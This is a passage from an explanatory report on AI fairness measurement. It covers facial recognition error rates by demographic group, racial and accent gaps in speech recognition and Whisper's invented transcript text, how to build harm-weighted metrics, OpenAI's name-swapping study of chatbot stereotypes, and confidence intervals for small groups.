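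In this kind of search, a false positive mainly affects the person wrongly suggested from the database, because police may treat them as a suspect. Most wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. Using a looser threshold of 0.7, the laboratory estimated what would happen if the demographic mix of the people searched for matched police arrest figures. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of those candidates. Officers review the candidates before acting on them, but the test did not measure how many mistakes they would catch.

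The police and the people in the database have different reasons to prefer one error over another. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Having fewer suspects can hinder an investigation. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of people found from 99.0% to 91.9%. But at 0.85, the system still found 97.4%, and the false positive rate for Black women fell from 9.9% to 1.2%.

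The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That would be an improvement if the gaps between groups are small, but a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that they are. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false positive rates were 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, yet the laboratory judged the differences between groups not statistically significant in its sample. A larger test might have detected them.

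## Speech recognition: what a standard metric settles and what it does not

Most teams have to choose between metrics, but speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, has an accepted one. The *word error rate* compares a system's transcript with a human transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) surveyed 305 recent speech recognition papers from Interspeech, a major conference, and found that 87% used the word error rate and 180 used no other metric.

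This agreement has allowed researchers to show that systems from many companies work worse for the same groups of people. The word error rate is a much weaker measure of how the errors affect those people, because it counts every wrong word equally.

### Two transcripts with the same score

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I have not taken the blue pills since Monday", and two systems each drop one of the nine words:

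| Transcript | Missing word | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I have not taken blue pills since Monday | the | 1 / 9 = 11% |
| I have taken the blue pills since Monday | not | 1 / 9 = 11% |

Dropping "the" from a transcript is harmless, but dropping "not" reverses the meaning. A system that tended to drop "the" for one group and "not" for another could still have the same error rate for both.

Errors like this occur in practice. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviews 32 studies of medical speech recognition. In radiology reports, systems sometimes wrote "one" instead of "none". In another study, systems from Google and Amazon misrecognized more than 90% of short sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no), usually omitting or garbling them.

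### Five commercial systems in 2020

The best-known fairness study to use the word error rate is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender.

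| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate, all five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (the most accurate system) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (the least accurate system) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, all five systems | 41% | 21% |
| Women, all five systems | 30% | 17% |
| Recordings with an error rate above 50% | 23% | 1.6% |

The most accurate system made more errors for Black speakers than the least accurate one made for white speakers. The last row shows how much an average can understate a disparity. The average error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but Black speakers were 14 times as likely to get a transcript with an error rate above 50%, which the researchers treated as unusable.

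The recordings of Black speakers, from North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York, came from a different collection than those of white speakers, from California, so differences in how the interviews were recorded may have contributed to the gap. Word choice does not explain the gap, which was just as large when Black and white speakers used identical phrases. Dialect probably explains part of it. In a sample of 150 recordings, Black speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English tended to have higher error rates. Speakers in Rochester used few of these features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

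### Measurements by race and accent in 2026

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the disparity remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. This avoids having to compare two separate collections. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models, and the difference from white speakers was statistically clear for eight of them.

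The exception was Whisper large-v3, a model from OpenAI. A comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR shows why a small gap can mislead:

| | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are almost equal, but Qwen still transcribes Black speakers more accurately. Whisper's gap is small because it makes so many errors for white speakers. Its error rate for Black speakers was also 3.1 times its rate for the ethnic group it transcribed most accurately.

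Gaps in error rates between accents have also persisted. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the newest system's gap had returned to the average for the whole period.

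This is good evidence that large gaps remain, but weaker evidence that they aren't shrinking. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap would have to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents after seeing the results also makes the gaps look somewhat larger.

Metzger and colleagues argue that developers guard against performance losses on the speech they test. A shared metric does little for groups missing from the shared tests. The developers' own reports contained 61 evaluations on English speech, but only 12 accounted for varied accents. When a new system did worse than an earlier one, the decline was usually larger for the minority accent. In the worst case, a model from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

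### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems based on generative AI can add whole sentences that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in transcripts of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, in April 2023 and around the start of May. To find invented text, they looked for transcripts that were longer than the human version and differed between the two runs, then checked them by hand.

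Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of those of a comparison group. In one case, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, for example because they added violence, false names or medical conditions. The true number was probably higher, since the method compared two runs of Whisper and missed any invented text that was the same in both.

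The word error rate counts invented words as insertions, but it barely shows the problem. Suppose every recording contains 15 words and each invention adds another 15. Inventions in 1.7% of one group's recordings and 1.2% of the other's would then raise their error rates by 1.7 and 1.2 percentage points. The half-point gap would be easy to overlook, and a few repeated words could produce the same gap. Readers can often spot an ordinary mistake such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", but a fluent invented sentence has no visible sign of error.

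Long pauses seem to be one cause. On average, 41% of each recording of a person with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% in the other group. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 affected recordings still produced invented text, nine of them from people with aphasia. The researchers found no similar inventions when they gave the 187 recordings to competing services. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so other services might fail on different ones.

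A follow-up audit found a much larger disparity. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) confirmed 56 inventions in Whisper transcripts from October 2023, 53 of them in transcripts of people with aphasia. The inventions affected at least 1.2% of that group's recordings, compared with 0.2% of the comparison group's.

A later version of Whisper, large-v3, also inserts words that nobody said. When Ginjala and colleagues tested it on Indian-accented English, it inserted almost ten extra words for every hundred spoken, compared with about one for American accents. Many were loops of repeated words, but some changed the meaning. For example, "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The researchers found this pattern by counting insertions separately from other errors,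 which any team that calculates the word error rate can do without extra work.

The formula is undefined for recordings without speech, because it would divide by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The metric also leaves out people whose language a system doesn't support. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of Wolof, Igbo and Haitian Creole speakers, who may get no transcript to score.

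### Emotional language in home care

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) is a small study of which kinds of words speech recognition systems get wrong in home nursing visits. The researchers recorded 35 patients in New York and transcribed ten of the conversations by hand, five with Black patients and five with white patients. Amazon's general transcription system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. Its medical system did slightly worse for both groups, at 54% and 37%.

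The researchers then used software that sorts words into categories, such as emotional or social language, and compared how often each category appeared in the human and machine transcripts. If the human transcript had 20 emotional words and the machine transcript had 30, the discrepancy would be 50%. For Black patients, both Amazon systems had their largest discrepancies in emotional language. The general system also produced too few negations, such as "not", mainly for Black patients.

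The findings for social language are less clear. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ronquillo, 2026), a commentary on AI scribes (tools that turn conversations into clinical notes), states that the racial gaps were largest in emotional and social language. But the general system's discrepancy in social language was slightly larger for white patients. Both Amazon systems also made more errors on names of people, places and medicines for white patients, although the transcripts contained only 73 such names. Counting different words can therefore change which group appears worse served.

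These results justify studying emotional language and negation in a larger sample. With five patients in each group, one person whose speech was hard to transcribe could account for much of a gap between the groups. Category counts can also hide errors that cancel out. If a system drops "sad" from one sentence and wrongly adds "happy" to another, the number of emotional words stays the same.

### Proposals to measure meaning

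Several newer metrics give errors that change the meaning a higher penalty. Cheng and colleagues compared two of them with the word error rate. The *embedding error rate* reduces the penalty for a substitution with a similar meaning, and *semantic distance* estimates how far apart two whole sentences are in meaning. Three errors in a 69-word passage show the difference:

| Spoken | Transcribed | Word error rate | Embedding error rate | Semantic distance |
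|---|---|---|---|---|
| the store | this store | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.08 |
| a snack for | snack for | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| plastic snake | plastic snack | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.40 |

Semantic distance ranks the errors sensibly here, but the embedding error rate still gives a missing "a" the same penalty as transcribing "snake" as "snack".

Cheng and colleagues argue that these metrics detect burdens on particular speakers that the word error rate misses. Their statistical model explained 29% of the variation in the embedding error rate but only 4% of the variation in the word error rate. However, the model also included which system and dataset produced each result, so some of this difference may be unrelated to the speakers. A metric can also vary more between groups because it is biased.

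Measures of meaning can still miss an added or dropped negation. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives the example of "some mild pain" becoming "no mild pain", which a similarity score may treat as a small change. These measures can also miss cases where the system rewrites a dialect. If a speaker says "he a pastor" and the system writes "he's a pastor", the meaning is the same, but the transcript no longer records what the person said. That may be acceptable in a text message but not in a court record.

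Other proposals judge errors by their context or their effect on people. In October 2026, *SITAR* proposed a metric of "situational distortion", and *SMART* proposed assessing transcripts with contextual rubrics. A team could also weight each kind of error by severity. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, points to studies that compare speakers with different accents on how successful they feel and how much effort they spend fixing errors. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) calls for evaluations that focus on users' experience and the emotional impact of failures.

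Mei and colleagues recommend reporting several metrics, including a separate rate for invented text. In their audit of six services, people with aphasia had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the comparison group, and every other metric also showed worse results for them. Word error rate alone was therefore enough to show a disparity, but the rate of invented text revealed a distinct harm.

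### The case for keeping the word error rate

Researchers who add new metrics usually keep the word error rate so they can compare their results with earlier work. Mei and colleagues give this reason, as does *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), which tests systems on people whose speech muscles are weak or hard to control. The word error rate is also easy to check by hand, whereas a score from a language model may change when somebody updates that model.

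However, word error rates are comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way on similar recordings. One model that Ginjala and colleagues tested had an error rate of 1.8% on audiobooks and 32% on recordings people made on their phones. The fall in the error rate for Black speakers, from 35% in 2020 to 8.5% for one model in 2026, therefore doesn't measure progress, because the first figure comes from conversations and the second from people reading aloud.

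Researchers also clean transcripts before comparing them, for instance by removing "um" and repeated words. For speakers with aphasia, Mei and colleagues found that Whisper performed better than Amazon's system with minimal cleaning but worse with extensive cleaning. The six people with aphasia they surveyed all preferred the most heavily cleaned version, but a speech therapist might need the repetitions to follow a patient's recovery. The level of cleaning changed average error rates by less than two points, so it matters more for ranking similar systems than for detecting a gap of six to ten points.

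Comparability is a strong reason to keep reporting the word error rate, but it does little to justify leaving out other metrics. Metzger and colleagues could compare four years of systems because they ran all of them on the same recordings, and they could have calculated any other metric from the same transcripts. The word error rate is indispensable mainly when the older systems are no longer available and nobody kept their output. A team that stores its recordings, human transcripts and machine transcripts can apply a new metric to past versions of its system.

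## Building a metric from the harm it should detect

Speech recognition teams can at least start from the word error rate. A team with no standard metric can build its own by starting from the harm it wants to detect:

1. Name who the system could harm, and how.
2. State the *construct*, the thing the team wants to know but cannot observe directly.
3. Define what would count as evidence of it.
4. Choose what to count, how to label it and who assigns the labels.
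5. Decide how large a gap between groups would matter.
6. Compute the results for each group.

A text-prediction team that begins with harm might think of someone who writes in a second language, wants to turn down an invitation, and accepts the fluent suggestion "I look forward to seeing you there". The team then needs a metric that counts this acceptance as a failure. If the team begins with what its software already logs, it will probably choose the acceptance rate, which counts the same case as a success, and then look for reasons to think that this rate measures good service.

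### Separating a construct from its evidence

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow this approach from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and political ideology. They argue that many of the harms studied in AI fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. One of their examples is the care-management algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need.

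Even simple measurements rest on assumptions that can affect groups differently. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. A researcher who relied on these profiles would overestimate the average height difference between men and women.

The choice of what to count can also cause harm. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, measured income over one-month periods counted from the date a person applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month might receive one payment on March 30 and the next on April 29. If both fell in the same period, the system treated that person as earning £2,000 a month and paid too little.

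Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply the same ideas to generative AI. They recommend writing an explicit definition before building a classifier or instructing labelers. To measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups, for example, a team would:

- choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities
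- choose a definition of demeaning text, such as text with dehumanizing or offensive associations
- list the language patterns that count as evidence, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease
- decide how to combine the counts, in the simplest case by adding them up.

The team then decides who will look for these patterns. Linguists are trained to spot them, and members of the groups may notice things that others miss. Online workers probably cost the least but may need more training.

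Writing the definition first lets people without technical training take part. A disabled person who reads the definition might object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission that would be much harder to notice inside a trained classifier. Wallach and colleagues criticize StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, for largely skipping this stage, which left online workers to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

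This approach takes time, and it cannot settle which definition is right. Two teams could follow it carefully and still disagree about what counts as "inspirational", but they would know they disagreed about the definition and not the quality of a classifier.

### Decision trees and borrowed classifiers

Picking a formula from a list is quicker than building a metric. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) offers a decision tree for choosing among the standard definitions of fairness. Its example is an invented insurer whose software looks for fraudulent claims. Fraud is equally common among men and women, but the software clears 79% of men's honest claims and 57% of women's. It also catches half of men's frauds and 29% of women's. A decision tree can help the insurer choose which gap to close first and leaves a record of the reasons.

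The tree covers only systems that sort cases into classes, and many of its definitions require the correct answer for each case. A text-prediction tool does not sort anything, and its logs don't record what the writer meant to say. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022) raises similar objections to using an older decision tree, from the Aequitas toolkit, for recommendation systems. Users of that tree must decide whether an intervention is "punitive or assistive", which assumes some knowledge of policy jargon, and the tree was designed for yes-or-no classification. Recommendation systems rarely have a correct answer to check against unless the team assumes that engagement means success, which would bring the team back to usage metrics.

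Jacobs and Wallach object to treating the choice of fairness metric as a technical one. They see the dispute over whether COMPAS should equalize error rates or precision as a disagreement about values, and argue that conducting it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. A formula also cannot correct a bad label. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a false arrest counts as a new crime. A decision tree for choosing a metric is therefore most useful after a team has settled what its labels mean.

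A team can identify the right harm and still measure it badly by borrowing a classifier built for something else. *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance* (Sagae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a single use, writing product descriptions for online sellers. Sagae and colleagues tried it on Meta's Llama 3.2 11B and scored the output with a general-purpose toxicity classifier. Accuracy barely differed between product categories, but the average toxicity score was about 21 times as high for sexual wellness products as for appliances. Much of this gap probably comes from the classifier, which flags sexual terms that an accurate description of these products needs. Sagae and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of toxicity would have to be adapted to this use.

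### A labeled sample from the text-prediction tool

Suppose the text-prediction team has updated its tool since the earlier comparison of groups A and B. It wants to know how much of a burden bad suggestions now place on each group, so it defines four labels:

- A *useful* suggestion offers what the writer meant to say.
- A *useless* suggestion does not, but the writer can easily ignore it.
- A *misleading* suggestion reads well but says something the writer did not mean.
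- A *demeaning* suggestion insults or stereotypes a group of people.

If a suggestion fits more than one label, it gets the most serious one.

The team counts each suggestion shown and separately reports how often the tool offered nothing. The team also records how many people saw a demeaning suggestion, because five such suggestions might reach five people or only one.

Only the writers know what they meant, so volunteer writers from each group label each suggestion they were shown as useful, useless or misleading. If a suggestion refers to a group of people, members of that group judge whether it is demeaning. Before anyone sees the results, the team decides that neither group of writers should get misleading suggestions more than twice as often as the other. If the team waited, it could choose a limit that the tool already meets.

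The team labels 1,000 suggestions for each group:

| | Severity weight | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Useless | 1 | 690 | 650 |
| Misleading | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Demeaning | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Total if every failure weighs 1 | | 700 | 700 |
| Total with the severity weights | | 785 | 1,125 |

If the team counts every failure equally, each group has 700 failures, so there is no measured disparity. But group B gets misleading suggestions five times as often as group A, which is well over the team's limit.

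### Setting the severity weights

A *severity weight* represents how much worse one kind of error is than another. In the table, one demeaning suggestion counts as much as ten misleading ones or fifty useless ones. With these weights, group B's total is 43% higher than group A's.

The weight of 50 is a judgment about harm, so no measurement of the tool can show that it is right. A plain count of failures also involves such a judgment, because it gives an insult the same weight as a suggestion the writer barely noticed. Wallach and colleagues' simple sum of demeaning patterns likewise treats every pattern as equally bad.

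The developer should not set the weights alone. It benefits from low weights on the errors its tool makes most often, and its staff may rarely experience those errors. It could ask writers how many useless suggestions they would accept to avoid one misleading suggestion, much as LinkedIn asks people how much total activity they would give up for a more equal distribution. But averaging everyone's answers would let the majority decide how much an insult to a minority matters. The developer would do better to collect the answers by group and show the results under each group's weights, even if the final choice is left to negotiation.

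The table below shows how much the comparison depends on the weights:

| Weights for useless, misleading and demeaning | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 700 | 700 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 718 | 790 | 1.1 |
| 1, 5, 50 | 785 | 1,125 | 1.4 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 880 | 1,600 | 1.8 |
| 0, 5, 50 | 95 | 475 | 5.0 |

Group B never does better than group A here. To see why, give useless suggestions a weight of 1, and write *m* for the weight of a misleading suggestion and *d* for the weight of a demeaning one. Group B has 36 more misleading suggestions, four more demeaning ones and 40 fewer useless ones, so

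B's total − A's total = 36*m* + 4*d* − 40

This is zero when both weights are 1, and positive when at least one is above 1 and neither is below 1. People who think misleading and demeaning suggestions are worse than useless ones can therefore agree that the tool serves group B worse, even if they disagree about the exact weights and so about how much worse.

In other cases the weights decide which group comes out worse. Suppose a group D gets 300 useful suggestions, 640 useless, 59 misleading and one demeaning. With weights of 1, 5 and 50 for the last three, its total is 985, which is better than group B's 1,125. If the weight for demeaning suggestions falls to 10, group D scores 945 and group B 925, so group D is worse off. The team should then report that the ranking depends on how heavily it weights demeaning suggestions relative to misleading ones.

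A weighted total also lets improvements offset harm. If a demeaning suggestion has a weight of 50, replacing 51 useless suggestions with 50 useful ones and one demeaning one still improves the total by one point. Anyone who finds that trade unacceptable can set a separate limit on demeaning suggestions. Either way, the team should publish the four counts next to the total so that readers can apply their own weights.

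High weights also make the total sensitive to chance. Five demeaning suggestions account for 250 of group B's 1,125 points. Even if both groups got demeaning suggestions at the same rate, six of them would split at least as unevenly as five to one in about a fifth of samples. The gap in misleading suggestions, 45 against 9, is far too large to be due to chance. To find out whether the rate of demeaning suggestions differs between the groups, the team needs a larger sample or one that concentrates on texts likely to produce them.

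### OpenAI's study of fairness toward chatbot users

The largest published example of this approach is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether ChatGPT treats its users fairly. Most fairness research concerns people a system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. But people may use a chatbot more often to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A definition such as equal approval rates doesn't apply when the chatbot makes no approval decisions, and a request for a story has no single correct answer.

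The researchers therefore started from two possible harms to users: worse answers, and answers that reinforce harmful stereotypes. They looked for differences linked to the user's name. ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats, for example because its memory feature had stored it.

To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers took the first message of real conversations and had the model answer it for users with different names, typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. They stopped after one answer because a different answer could have changed what the user wrote next. Their data included 1.1 million requests from ChatGPT subscribers, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a story or debugging code. To limit how many private chats people would read, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, compare the answers. They used three measures.

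The first was *response quality*. GPT-4o scored answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the researchers also compared refusal rates.

The second was the rate of *harmful stereotypes*. GPT-4o compared two answers to the same request and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. For example, a user might ask for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting education projects to Mary and engineering projects to John would fit a stereotype.

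Chatbots vary their answers at random, so this can happen even if the name has no effect. If both names get education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs will fit the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the stereotypical ones:

net rate = share of stereotypical pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is zero. If Mary got education projects 60% of the time and John 50%, the stereotypical share would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and the reversed share 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The net rate would then be 10%, which equals the difference between 60% and 50%.

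In the first version of this measure, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer went to which group. It labeled almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They fixed much of the problem by withholding this information and asking GPT-4o which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

The third measure, *axes of difference*, looks for patterns that nobody specified in advance. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes differences, such as "uses simpler language". It then merges similar proposals and checks each one across thousands of pairs. The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant.

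### Results overall and by task

The researchers found no statistically significant differences in quality by gender or race. In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model.

The rate varied widely between tasks and was highest for open-ended requests. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, was above 2%, at least 20 times its overall rate. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written.

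The researchers also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On 19 tasks, the models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping after this stage. A metric that detects such a change is useful to a developer even if its absolute level is uncertain.

Racial stereotyping was generally less common than gender stereotyping. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Gender stereotypes were strongest for white-sounding names and weakest for Asian-sounding ones. Comparing only women and men overall would hide this difference.

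The differences were small. GPT-4o picked the answer given to the woman as having simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it picked the one written for the woman as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character in 52.7% of pairs.

### Agreement with human raters

To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers asked online workers to rate answers to publicly available requests. They then compared GPT-4o's ratings with the workers' average ratings:

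| What the raters judged | Correlation | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The gender results are the most trustworthy. Even there, the researchers chose 50 pairs that covered the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample in which nearly every pair is harmless. The results for Hispanic names are much weaker, so a low measured rate of stereotyping could mean that the models rarely stereotype Hispanic users or that GPT-4o often misses it. (Agreement on direction is a rougher guide, because many ratings were close to zero.)

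Eloundou and colleagues conclude that raters from other companies would not agree substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but in their figures Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names, twice that of GPT-4o. The sample is small, but a team that needs this comparison should test several raters rather than assume that the best one for gender is also the best for race.

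The definition may also be part of the problem. The published instructions call for judging whether a pair of answers represents a harmful stereotype but don't explain what makes a stereotype harmful. People can reasonably disagree about whether recommending an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name qualifies. A written definition of the kind Wallach and colleagues recommend would not end that disagreement, but it would specify which view both the people and the model should apply.

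### What name-swapping cannot detect

Swapping names keeps everything else in the request the same, so it cannot detect harm that comes from what people write or how they write it. If a chatbot gives worse answers to requests in a particular dialect, sending one of those requests under the name Emily and then under Lakisha would produce two equally bad answers, so the test would show no gap. It would also miss worse answers for people with limited English and weak performance on topics that matter mainly to one group.

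The metric also misses stereotypes that appear regardless of who the user is. If a chatbot always makes the scientist in a story a man, the user's name has no effect and the net rate is zero. Replaying the first message also can't detect differences that develop over a long conversation.

A name is also an imperfect signal of who someone is. The study covered two genders and four racial or ethnic groups but left out age, social class, and other traits. It used mostly American data on names and included only requests in English. Other researchers have found that different signals for the same group can lead to different conclusions, so a small gap between names doesn't show that the gap between the people who have them is small.

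### Later versions of OpenAI's measure

OpenAI has kept a narrower version of the stereotype measure in its system cards, where it reports tests of new models. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the user gives a name typical of men or women and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still rates the answers. The test uses just over 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini, an earlier model, had shown a lot of bias in answering them. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 and showed no clear difference from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. The card for GPT-5.6 also includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

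Choosing difficult requests is a sensible way to study a rare failure. At a rate of 0.1%, 600 ordinary requests would produce less than one stereotypical answer on average. But OpenAI then divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use, because it considers the requests about ten times as difficult. Dividing by ten doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it assumes the same factor holds for each. A newer model may have different weaknesses from GPT-4o mini, and requests chosen for the older model's failures could miss them.

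OpenAI has also built a metric for a different harm, political bias. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes starting from a definition, collecting a representative set of requests, and scoring the answers for several kinds of bias seen in earlier models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than previous models. As with the text-prediction tool, a single percentage like this depends on the weight given to each kind of bias.

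The fairness results in the GPT-5.5 card do not include race, quality or individual tasks. Good scores on this test are therefore evidence about gender stereotypes in difficult requests, but not about how the newer models treat users with Hispanic names, the group for which GPT-4o's ratings agreed least with human ratings.

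## Checking whether a new metric can be trusted

Before a team acts on a new metric, it should test the metric's reliability and validity. A *reliable* metric gives consistent results across repeated measurements. A *valid* metric measures the construct it is supposed to measure, and does so equally well for each group. A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, groups A and B might both accept 31% of the text-prediction tool's suggestions every month, even though the tool serves B worse.

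### How far chance can move a small group's result

The fraud detector caught 36 of 40 frauds in group A and 4 of 10 in group B, so its recall was 90% and 40%. With so few frauds, another batch of transactions could easily have given different figures. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

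(*k* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(*np*(1 − *p*) + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84)

Here *n* is the number of frauds, *k* is the number caught, and *p* is *k* / *n*. This gives 0.43 ± 0.26 for group B, or about 17% to 69%, and about 77% to 96% for group A.

The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the ten missed frauds had fallen at random among the 50, six or more would have landed in group B about once in 500 times. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 to 74 percentage points. To estimate group B's recall to within ten points either way, the team would need about 90 frauds from that group, or about 1,800 transactions at a base rate of 5%.

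Overlapping intervals would not show that the groups are equal. If the detector had caught seven of the ten frauds in group B, the interval for recall in that group would be 40% to 89%, which overlaps with group A's. The true gap could then be zero or 50 points.

Confidence intervals also account only for chance, not for frauds that victims never reported, and they usually assume that the cases are independent. If one criminal made four of group B's ten fraudulent transfers, the team has less information than ten separate frauds would provide. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI scribes, had this problem because several notes described the same medical consultation. It therefore resampled whole consultations to calculate its intervals, which made the interval for the share of suspected errors that its review confirmed about twice as wide.

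A team with many small groups can use a *pooled model*, which combines each group's result with the results of the others. A simple version is:

pooled recall = (*n* × group's own recall + *m* × overall recall) / (*n* + *m*)

The number *m* sets how strongly the model pulls each group toward the overall figure, and the model estimates *m* from how much the groups differ. If *m* is 10, group B's recall becomes (10 × 40% + 10 × 80%) / 20 = 60%, and group A's becomes 88%. The multilevel model in the Bing audit treated rare combinations of age, gender and topic in a similar way.

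Pooling is useful when a team compares, say, 20 combinations of age and region, because it keeps a group with only two frauds from ranking best or worst by chance. With only two groups, the data give little basis for choosing *m*. Pooling can also hide a real disparity. Here it reduces the gap from 50 points to 28, so a team that uses it should publish the original counts too.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

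If a metric scores a language model's answers, the team should repeat the measurement with different prompts. Vladimirova and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They had it write about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as CEOs, nurses, engineers or teachers. They requested a job applicant's profile, a story, an account of a workplace incident or a hiring memo, and worded each type of request five ways. They ran every prompt five times at each of two randomness settings, which produced 3,200 answers.

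A program then searched the answers for 12 words such as "submissive", "traditional" and "radical". A simple audit rule would flag a group if more than 5% of the answers about it contained one of these words.

| | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
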